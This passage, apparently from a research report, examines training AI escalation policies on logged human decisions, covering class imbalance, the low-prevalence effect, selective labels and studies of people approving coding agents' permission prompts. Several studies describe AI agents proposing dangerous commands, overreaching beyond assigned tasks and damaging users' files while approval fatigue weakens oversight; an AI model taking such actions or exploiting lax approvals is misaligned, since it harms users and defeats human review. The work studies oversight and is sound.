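Logit adjustment changes the log-odds directly. After training, the system can add ln 999, or about 6.9, to the log-odds of harm and escalate when the result is positive. This produces the same decisions as a 0.1% threshold. Developers can instead put an adjustment based on class frequencies in the loss function, so that the model must score rare examples higher during training. This can change what the model learns.

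SMOTE, the subject of Intharah and colleagues' survey, creates artificial examples. It picks a rare example xᵢ and one of its nearest rare neighbours xⱼ, and adds a new point at

x = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new points fill the space between known examples, which helps only if real cases of the same kind occur there. They also change the distribution of features within the rare class. For this reason, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) finds that a formula like King and Zeng's can repair the probabilities after common examples are deleted, but not after SMOTE.

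Elkan doubts that rebalancing improves the models much. In a Bayesian classifier, which models each class separately, it changes only the estimated base rate. In a decision tree, it has little or no effect on how the tree splits the data, but it does affect pruning, which removes branches that seem unhelpful. The popular C4.5 method often prunes a tree for rare events down to a single node that puts every case in the common class. Elkan advises training on the data as they are, avoiding pruning and applying the cost threshold to the resulting probabilities.

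### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

Reweighting changes which training errors a model makes, but a network with enough parameters can classify every training example correctly and make none. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weights of up to 256 to 1 in either direction. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images classified as dogs. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

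The mathematics of the log loss suggests why. Let m be the margin of a training example, here the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. When m is large, the loss on the example is approximately e^(−m). A weight of 999 turns this into

999 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 6.9)),

which is the loss of an unweighted example with a margin smaller by 6.9. If the model classifies every example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by increasing all the margins, and a fixed difference of 6.9 matters less and less. For linear models, earlier theory had shown that training approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. The position of that boundary depends on where the examples are and not on their weights.

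Byrd and Lipton partly restored the effect of the importance weights with an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, but not with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. But the penalty makes the importance weights hard to use, because the effective cost ratio then depends on the penalty's strength as well as on the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later formally explained why the effect fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

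Reweighting the loss can still help if training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With reweighting, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both methods eventually reach the same solution. An organisation that relies on early stopping for rare costly cases needs to keep some of its few examples out of training to judge when to stop.

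Other loss functions have a more lasting effect. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. It also cites evidence that a "vector scaling" loss, which can multiply the model's scores as well as shift them, can overcome this. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that the ordinary log loss often performs very poorly on rare classes in such models, and that logit adjustment and a related margin adjustment both help when well tuned.

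Researchers disagree about which class should get the larger margin. For data that a straight boundary can separate, Cao and colleagues (2019) recommended margins in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the class size. With 200 costly and 99,800 harmless examples, the costly class would get a margin 4.7 times as large as the harmless one. In *Balancing the Scales*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025) recommended margins in direct proportion to the cube root of the class size. With the same examples, the harmless class would get a margin 7.9 times as large as the costly one.

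The two recommendations conflict because they are designed to minimise different things. Cortes and colleagues minimise the overall error rate, in which a miss counts the same as a needless review. Cao and colleagues minimise the average of the two classes' error rates, which in the example makes a miss count 499 times as much. Under the cost rule, a miss should count 999 times as much, so Cao and colleagues' objective is much closer to what an escalation policy needs.

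Cortes and colleagues also prove that reweighting does not, in general, minimise the overall error rate, which is a reason to avoid it only if that is the goal. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, with the largest class 200 times the size of the smallest, reweighting reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 92.4%, while their own method raised it to 96.1%. The test images had the same imbalance as the training images, so these scores give more weight to common classes, as agreement does in the comparison of policies A and B.

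### Is imbalance itself the problem?

These remedies may be unnecessary. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, applying the cost threshold to them gives the lowest expected cost those probabilities allow, however rare the costly cases are. Rebalancing then mostly repeats the threshold's effect.

Evidence from medicine supports this view. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained risk models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They compared the original data with three kinds of resampling that made the two classes equal in size. Resampling did not improve the models' ranking of patients by risk, and it made their predicted probabilities less accurate, raising the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) by 0.029 to 0.080.

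Intharah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about SMOTE for tabular data. In their own tests, SMOTE made the Brier score worse in 470 of 636 comparisons. With strong learning methods it did no better than class weights, and a tuned threshold gave a better balance of accuracy between the classes. They also found 14 earlier studies that measured calibration with and without oversampling, and in 9 of those, oversampling made it worse. Of the 110 published applications of resampling they examined in full, only 9 compared it with class weights or a tuned threshold, and only 2 assessed calibration.

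*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* is more favourable to SMOTE. It reports that SMOTE does little damage to calibration in models built from many decision trees, and that the improvement in ranking usually makes up for it. Deleting common examples is much more harmful, and the damage grows steeply as the imbalance increases.

None of this research settles what happens at a base rate of 0.2%. The rarest outcome in Andersen and colleagues' data occurred in 1.85% of cases, more than nine times that rate. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* finds that when common examples outnumber rare ones by about 70 to 1, the main problem is how few examples remain after deletion. The ratio in the running example is 499 to 1.

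The defence of leaving the data alone also depends on calibrated probabilities, which are hard to get from a few examples. Suppose a log contains 500 cases of a kind that causes harm 0.4% of the time, four times the threshold. It will contain two costly examples on average, and there is a 13% chance that it contains none. Weighting can't help if there are no costly examples, and if there are two, a weight of 999 increases their influence on the model but adds no information about what other costly cases look like.

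The estimate may then depend mostly on an assumption built into the method. One common method for decision trees smooths the estimate for a group of n cases, k of them harmful, to (k + 1)/(n + 2). A group of 500 cases with no harm gets an estimate of 0.2%, so the system escalates all of them. It would do the same for any harmless group of fewer than 998 cases. A method with weaker smoothing might escalate none of these cases.

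A large network that fits all its training examples can keep reducing the loss by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1, so a stated risk of 0.01% may be a poor estimate of the actual risk. *Calibrate* (2022) reports experiments in which predictions for the most common class stayed well calibrated as the classes became more imbalanced, while predictions for the rarer classes became increasingly overconfident. Developers can recalibrate a model on data kept out of training, but they need enough costly cases in those data to estimate how often harm follows a score near the threshold.

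Calibration also can't fix a policy that is trained to predict people's escalation choices instead of harm. Suppose people escalate 1 in 2,000 cases of a certain kind, although 1 in 100 causes harm. A perfectly calibrated policy copied from their choices gives these cases a score of 0.05%. Even with the cut-off lowered to 0.1%, the system acts alone on every one of them. A larger log of the same choices would make the 0.05% estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to the 1% rate of harm.

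## How reliable are the logged choices when danger is rare?

People miss a larger share of dangerous cases when such cases are rare. If only 0.2% of the cases in a log are dangerous, the logged choices therefore tend to be least reliable on those cases, which matter most. Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search since 2005, and in 2026 several teams measured how people respond when AI agents ask for permission to act.

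### The prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search displays for a target and varied how often it was present. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect with baggage X-rays, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

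Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working clinic whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were visible.

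The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that, if anything, this should have made the radiologists less careful there, so the measured effect would be smaller than the real one.

How often each kind of target appears also affects how reliably people find it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A security team that finds real attacks every day may therefore miss a kind of attack that occurs once a year.

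The usual explanation is a shift in the decision criterion, the strength of evidence a person requires before reporting a target. At a base rate of 0.2%, a person who escalates only when harm is more likely than not needs evidence that is 499 times as probable in a harmful case as in a harmless one. Under the cost threshold of 0.1%, a ratio of about 0.5 is enough, so the person should escalate even some cases where the evidence slightly favours "harmless".

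A shift in the criterion should also change the number of false alarms. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, cites a simulated baggage search in which false alarms rose when targets were present 98% of the time. In the mammography study, false positives were lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though the difference could be chance. In the standard signal-detection model, where the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of case, if only the criterion shifts, raising misses from 12% to 30%, false positives fall from 27% to about 10%. That is a larger drop than the study found, so the radiologists in the clinic were probably also worse at telling the cases apart.

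People may miss rare targets for several reasons. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and their attention is less drawn to items that resemble the target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention. The cause affects how much a model can learn from the log. If people only require stronger evidence before escalating, they still escalate dangerous-looking cases more often than others, and a model with a lower cut-off can use that difference. If they never noticed the danger, their choices contain no information about it.

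Feedback may also affect how often people miss rare targets. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searches in which 80% or 20% of displays had a target. The 106 participants who received feedback after each display missed more targets at 20%. The 98 who received no feedback did not reliably miss more at 20%, but they raised more false alarms. Analysts who never learn about the attacks they missed may resemble the group without feedback, which would make their logs more reliable than the other studies suggest. But 20% is common compared with most dangers. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate of real targets well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks.

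### Permission prompts in Claude Code

When a coding agent such as Claude Code asks the user for permission to run a command, it has already escalated, and the logged choice is the user's answer. A policy trained on these answers predicts whether the user would approve a command and, if so, runs it without asking. A refusal in this log therefore corresponds to "escalate" in the running example.

Users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of commands if 0.2% were dangerous. Users can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the design.

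Anthropic's experiment is more informative because the right answer was known. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it had no effect. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check that Anthropic has since made the default in Claude Code blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Only 6 of the commands that the testers refused got past the automated check, so using both would have stopped 943.

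Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and don't show how any one tester changed over a session. The drop is consistent with what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

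The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment in support of its new default. Developers protecting their own files may well be more careful, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

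Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes.

Many approvals in such a log involve no judgement of the particular command. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let all actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt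 showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Reports of damage can't show how often approval works, since they leave out the dangerous commands that users refused.

If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harm, the threshold in the running example rises from 0.1% to about 0.74%. Escalating all 100,000 cases would then cost 272,800, compared with 200,000 for reviewing none.

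### Approvals in a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. People in one group had to decide on every action, and they approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions. In another group, a model handled some of the routine actions, and people approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions.

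People in the remaining group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four broad kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked them about actions outside the task, they approved 66.8%. After adjustment, this rate was 26.4 percentage points higher than in the group that decided on every action (95% interval 14.7 to 38.1). The rules may not have caused the whole difference, because this group saw prompts only for the kinds of action it had marked "ask".

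Participants sometimes approved actions that they had said before the task the assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where they had to decide on such an action. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the context. Yan's overreach actions also include harmless ones, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, an approval in the log may be a poor guide to what the person wants.

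### Random and systematic errors

Let a be the share of one kind of dangerous case that people stop. The right answer for every such case is to stop it, so a perfect model would predict 1. A model that learns from n past decisions on this kind of case instead predicts roughly a. Its average squared error is

(1 − a)² + a(1 − a)/n.

The first term is systematic error, which stays the same however large the log is, and the second is random error, which shrinks as the log grows. For the Claude Code testers, a is 0.136 and n is 1,053, so the systematic error is about 0.75 and the random error is about 0.0001.

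If a copied policy stops a case whenever it predicts a more than 50% chance that a person would, it does whatever most people did, so it can be better or worse than the people it copies. For a kind of case that the model can recognise, the policy stops every case if people stop 70% of them, but none if people stop 13.6%.

In the running example, people caught 120 of the 200 costly cases. Even if a model that copies their choices can recognise every kind of case, the number it catches depends on how those 120 are spread.

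| What people did | Caught by people | Caught by the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Caught 60% of every kind | 120 | 200 |
| Caught all of 120 obvious cases and none of 80 subtle ones | 120 | 120 |
| Caught 90% of 100 obvious cases and 30% of 100 subtle ones | 120 | 100 |

Yan's results show how easily a copy that follows the majority can switch from stopping most actions to allowing most of them. In the group that decided on every action, most people denied six of the seven actions outside the task. A copy that could tell the actions apart would stop those six, or 86%, although the people stopped only 60%. Among people who had chosen "ask", a majority approved six of the same seven actions. A copy of their choices would stop only one, or 14%, although the people stopped 33% of the actions they were shown.

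Visual search experiments suggest which misses repeat. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe had people look for a letter T among Ls and showed every display twice. If people miss a share m₁ of targets the first time and m₂ the second time, they should miss both times in m₁ × m₂ of displays if misses are random, and in the smaller of m₁ and m₂ if people always miss the same targets. With clearly visible letters, the result was almost exactly m₁ × m₂. With letters of varying contrast on a noisy background, some misses were repeatable, especially for the faintest targets. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found a similar pattern in another experiment, where people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of displays, against 6.8% expected by chance.

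This suggests that logged choices are better training data for obvious dangers than for subtle ones. People mostly miss an obvious danger through lapses, which average out if most people catch it most of the time. However, misses that are random in Li and colleagues' sense can still become a systematic error in a copied policy. If each tester had a 13.6% chance of refusing the dangerous command, a policy that copied the most common choice would still approve it every time.

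Lowering the cut-off can recover some of the information in the minority's choices. If users refuse 3% of ordinary commands and 13.6% of dangerous ones, a cut-off of 10% separates the two. But those figures come from different groups of people, and after 50 prompts the testers' refusal rate was only about 5%, which is below that cut-off. The model must also be able to recognise dangerous commands from the features in the log. If one command in 500 is dangerous and the model cannot distinguish it from the other 499, the refusal rate for the whole group is 3.02%, barely above the ordinary 3%. Even if people refused every dangerous command, the rate would be only 3.19%.

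A model trained on logged approvals can also treat fatigue as a preference. Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when to check in with a developer, prompts the developer less often about a file after repeated approvals. If the developer has stopped reading the prompts, each careless approval makes the next prompt less likely. For this reason, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Training only on decisions from early in a session would help, but the Claude Code testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at that stage.

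### When people judge requests well

People treat some requests more cautiously than others. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. These are self-reports, and a third of the respondents also said they had become less careful over time. But Yan's participants behaved similarly. When they had to decide on every action, they approved the call to the airport 88.2% of the time and a public post about the user's travels only 20.6% of the time. A policy trained on choices like these could learn a useful distinction between requests people usually approve and those they usually reject.

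Better information also reduces unsafe approvals. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made a total of 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
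|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked to the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Linking them to the overall effect may have helped too, but the adjusted difference from the log was −7.9 percentage points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8), so there may be no real difference. The version with the best result also took twice as long as the short prompt and led people to refuse a few more legitimate requests.

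Hossain and colleagues' volunteers faced an unsafe request half the time. The prevalence effect suggests that they would have caught a smaller share of these requests if they had been rare. Still, the study gives organisations a reason to record what each person saw before choosing. An approval based on a short description and one based on the full history differ in quality as evidence, and giving them equal weight in training ignores that difference.

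Organisations can also try to make people more alert to rare dangers. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a target that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 test displays with immediate feedback helped them find more of the real targets without a noticeable rise in false alarms. Earlier attempts to reduce missed targets, including forcing people to wait before answering, had often failed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets also improved detection of rare ones, although a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

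Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. An organisation could similarly add test cases to its reviewers' work and train a policy on the choices they make under those conditions. But Becker and colleagues found that the benefit came mainly from making people look for features of the test targets, so it may not extend to dangers that look different.

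## What does the log not show about the choice that was not made?

In each case, the system either acted alone or escalated, so even a log of careful choices doesn't show what the other option would have led to. Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes. For each case, let Y_A be 1 if harm follows when the system acts alone and 0 if not, and define Y_E the same way for escalation. Both values exist before anyone decides, but the log can hold at most one of them.

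An escalation policy depends on the difference between the two, which is the harm that a review prevents. Escalating is cheaper on average when

C × [P(Y_A = 1 | x) − P(Y_E = 1 | x)] > R.

The earlier rule for imperfect reviewers, h > R/(q × C), is the same condition when the first probability is h and the second is (1 − q) × h.

A review sometimes also reveals what would have happened without it. An analyst who finds an intruder behind an alert knows that closing the alert would have let the attack continue. A log that records only whether harm followed loses this information. In the running example, if reviews prevented the harm in the 120 costly cases that people caught, those rows show no harm, and the cases that worried people most appear safe. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this an intervention effect in *Ground(less) Truth*, and cite evidence that models which ignore it underestimate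 the risk for the high-risk people whom an intervention would help most. An organisation therefore needs to record what each review found as well as what happened afterwards.

### Selective labels in bail and at hotlines

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains selective labels with the example of bail. A judge in the United States decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court learns whether a defendant would return for the next hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies this decision with data on 758,027 defendants in New York City. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The data has no such outcome for the 26.4% who were not released.

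A court learns the outcome when the judge does not intervene, but a hotline learns it only when a worker does. This determines which mistakes each can count. Kleinberg and colleagues could count the missed court dates that jailing more of the released defendants would have prevented, but not those that releasing jailed defendants would have caused. A security team that learns the truth only from reviews can count its needless escalations but not its missed ones, so its log is most informative about the less serious mistake.

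Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. A diagnostic test's measured accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients receive the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to a 1983 paper on diagnostic tests.

### Missing outcomes recorded as harmless

Many organisations treat a case as harmless unless someone reports otherwise, as Sophos does with closed alerts. In the running example, suppose 30 of the 80 costly cases that people let through are later discovered, perhaps through customer complaints. The other 50 are then labelled harmless in the training data.

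If every missed case has the same chance s of surfacing, here 30/80 or 37.5%, the recorded rate of harm among unreviewed cases is s × h. A system that relies on a model trained on these labels escalates when s × h > R/C, so h must exceed 0.27% instead of 0.1%. Suppose 40 of 20,000 unreviewed cases of one kind are costly. The true rate is 0.2%, so such cases should go to a person. But only 15 of the 40 surface, so the recorded rate is 0.075% and the system acts alone. Over the next 20,000 such cases, acting alone costs 40,000, while reviewing them all would cost 20,000.

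Labels are least accurate for the kinds of case that people rarely review, because reviewed cases get correct labels. Some kinds of missed case are also probably discovered more often than others. An attack that locks a company's files will probably be discovered, while a quiet theft of data may not be. If no missed case of a certain kind is ever discovered, the recorded risk for unreviewed cases of that kind is zero, however large the log is.

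The same labels distort testing. A policy that escalates only the 150 costly cases known to the organisation, judged by the log, costs 150 and misses nothing, but its true cost is 50,150. A perfect policy escalates all 200 costly cases at a cost of 200, but 50 of those escalations look needless in the log. Anyone who compared the two policies on this log would choose the wrong one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes this problem to test data that come from the decision process a new system is supposed to improve.

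### Weighting the reviewed cases

An organisation could instead train only on the 2,000 reviewed cases. Of these, 6% are costly, compared with 0.08% of the unreviewed cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that such a model estimates P(Y = 1 | x, D = 1), the risk of cases that people chose to review, instead of P(Y = 1 | x). The two are equal if people's choices depend only on the features in the log. Even then, the model has few examples of the kinds of case that people seldom review, and has to extrapolate their risk from the others.

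Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this uneven mix. Let e(x) be the probability that people review a case with features x. Each reviewed case gets a weight of 1/e(x), and the estimated share of harmful cases among all n cases is

(1/n) × Σ DᵢYᵢ / e(xᵢ).

A reviewed case that had a 1% chance of review gets a weight of 100, so it represents itself and 99 similar cases that nobody reviewed. The estimate is correct on average, because such a case enters the sum one time in 100 and then counts 100 times.

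An estimate that is correct on average helps little when costly cases are rare. Suppose the log has 10,000 cases of one kind, 40 of them costly, and people reviewed 1% at random. There is a 67% chance that they reviewed none of the 40. The estimated risk is then 0%, and the system would act alone on every case of this kind, at a cost of 40,000 per 10,000 cases instead of 10,000. If they reviewed one costly case, the estimate is 1%, and each further one adds another 1%, so the estimate can't come close to the true rate of 0.4%.

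Researchers often cap the weights to make such estimates steadier. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) used a cap of 10. In the example, that cap would lower the average estimate from 0.4% to 0.04%, below the cost threshold.

Gao and colleagues use weights to learn which cases a person should decide. Their title refers to logs that contain only the result of the action someone chose, which researchers call bandit feedback. For each case, the log has an action aᵢ and a reward rᵢ. The method maximises

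Σ { d(xᵢ) × (rᵢ − R) + [1 − d(xᵢ)] × [π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ },

where d(x) is the probability of giving the case to a person, R is the cost of that person's time, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the algorithm and the person choose the logged action. The first term uses the logged reward as it stands, because a person earned it. The second gives more weight to actions that the algorithm would choose more often than the person did.

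The tests used sentences that five crowd workers had labelled. When each human decision reduced the reward by 0.05, the workers alone earned a total reward of 235 and the algorithm alone earned 231. The combined system earned 238, or 257 if it could also choose which worker to ask. When the deduction was 0.3, the combined system did no better than the algorithm alone. Every logged action in these tests had a known reward, but an escalation log that doesn't record what happens after the system acts alone has no rᵢ for most of its rows.

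Weighting also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case had some chance of review. If e(x) = 0, the weight 1/e(x) is undefined. The calculation still runs, because the data contain no reviewed cases of that kind, so those cases add nothing to the sum and count as harmless. Overlap fails wherever a fixed rule makes the decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A security team that closes every alert about a trusted program has the same gap, and collecting more logs under the same rule would not fill it.

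### An error that the observed cases hid

The same paper looked for the effects of this gap in 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children, made to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline between 2010 and 2014. Each referral had more than 800 variables. The outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within 730 days. The researchers trained one model to predict the worker's decision and another, trained on the screened-in calls, to predict placement.

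On the real data, the placement model predicted fairly low risk for the calls that workers almost always screened out, so the two models mostly agreed. This was an easy test because few screened-out calls were that predictable, so the researchers built a semi-synthetic version in which they knew the right answers. They kept the real decision and outcome only for calls that the first model gave more than a 90% chance of being screened in, and relabelled the rest as screened out and harmless.

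The placement model trained on the observed outcomes did not generalise to these harmless calls. It performed very poorly when it had to pick out only the riskiest calls, but this showed up only on a test set that included calls that had been confidently screened out.

The researchers labeled the extra test cases with the workers' decisions, which assumes that people are right when they consistently agree. The semi-synthetic data was constructed to make this true. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary test can hide a large error, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens. If analysts consistently close a dangerous kind of alert, adding their decisions to the test set would make the mistake look correct.

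### Facts that the person saw but the log omits

Even with plenty of overlap, weighting fails if there is hidden confounding, which occurs when information missing from the log affects both people's choices and the outcome. Suppose 10,000 alerts look identical in the log. Analysts know from phone calls that 9,000 come from planned maintenance, and they close those. They review the other 1,000 and find 20 attacks. Suppose also that any attack behind a closed alert would have come to light.

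| Basis for the decision | Estimated chance of harm | Action | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 reviewed alerts | 2% | Escalate all 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The 9,000 closed alerts | 0% | Act alone on all 10,000 | 20,000 |
| The true rate for all alerts | 0.2% | Escalate all 10,000 | 10,000 |
| What the analysts knew | 0% or 2% | Escalate 1,000 | 1,000 |

The closed alerts make this kind of alert look safe only because the analysts chose which ones to close. Inverse-probability weighting doesn't help, because it gives each reviewed alert a weight of 10 and so estimates 200 attacks where there are 20. The error can't be detected from the log, since all the alerts have the same features and 10% of them were reviewed. Even with the true attack rate, a policy that lacks the information from the phone calls costs ten times as much as the analysts' choices.

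Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same problem in bail decisions. Suppose judges never release young defendants with gang tattoos, and the data do not include tattoos. A model trained on the young defendants they did release will underestimate the risk of releasing all young defendants.

Hidden facts matter more in some settings than in others. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' release decisions, and found that releasing defendants in the order it predicted gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. They conclude that whatever else influenced the judges was mostly noise. Hotline workers differ from these judges because they hear the caller, which gives them information the model lacks. Gao and colleagues assume there is no hidden confounding, and acknowledge that data alone generally can't establish this.

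### Comparing lenient and strict decision makers

One way around the missing outcomes is to compare people who make different choices on similar cases. In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. They started with the defendants released by the lenient judges, because they knew those outcomes. They then calculated what would have happened if the defendants a model ranked riskiest had been jailed until the release rate matched that of the stricter judges. This is the "contraction" method from *The Selective Labels Problem*.

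The stricter judges' extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The model's choices would have reduced them by 20.1%, a figure calculated without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. Rambachan has since estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

The comparison assumes that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and that the lenient ones are not unusually good at noticing hidden dangers. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the second assumption by training a model on the defendants released by lenient judges. Its predictions also fitted the outcomes of defendants whom stricter judges released.

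Evaluating a policy that also releases people whom judges jailed does require a guess about how those people would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that such a policy, releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did, would reduce missed court dates by 24.7% if jailed defendants behaved like released ones with the same features. When they assumed the worst case, that every defendant whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court, the policy kept 58.3% of its advantage.

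Security teams could compare analysts in the same way, but the method would be less useful to them. If outcomes exist only for reviewed alerts, the most cautious analyst supplies the most labels. If that analyst reviews 4% of alerts, the team can test policies that review a subset of that 4%, but not one like policy B in the earlier example, which escalates 10% of cases and catches many that people let through. The team could test extra reviews only if attacks behind closed alerts reliably came to light, as missed court dates do.

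### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An organisation can also work out the best and worst that the missing outcomes could be. If people review a share e of some kind of case and find harm in a share p of those reviews, then

e × p ≤ h ≤ e × p + (1 − e).

The lower bound is the base rate if all unreviewed cases are harmless, and the upper bound is the base rate if they are all harmful. In the running example, e is 2% and p is 6%, so the base rate lies between 0.12% and 98.12%. Even the lower bound is above the cost threshold of 0.1%, which proves that reviewing everything costs less than reviewing nothing. To prove that acting alone costs less, the upper bound would have to be below 0.1%, which requires people to have reviewed more than 99.9% of the cases. Without further assumptions, a log can therefore justify escalating a kind of case but almost never acting alone on it.

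Bounds can still show which of two policies is better. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for two groups of people. When the data show that an existing algorithm does not make the best possible trade-off, the paper constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. Its exact estimates require overlap and the assumption that cases with the same features have the same risk whether or not their outcomes were recorded.

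Narrower bounds require outside information, such as an instrument, which is a variable that influences the choice but affects the outcome only through that choice. The assignment of a strict or lenient judge might be one. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) simulated 12,000 cases with increasingly strong hidden confounding. Methods that assumed no hidden confounding became much less accurate. The bounds from the instrument stayed valid but grew wider, so the policies based on them gradually got worse too.

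*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates an upper limit on a model's error across the whole population. It finds that other methods make models look much safer than they are. The limit was valid on average when samples were reasonably large and selection was modest. Selection is probably stronger than that in a log where analysts reviewed 2% of alerts, chosen because they looked dangerous.

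### Policies that allow for hidden facts

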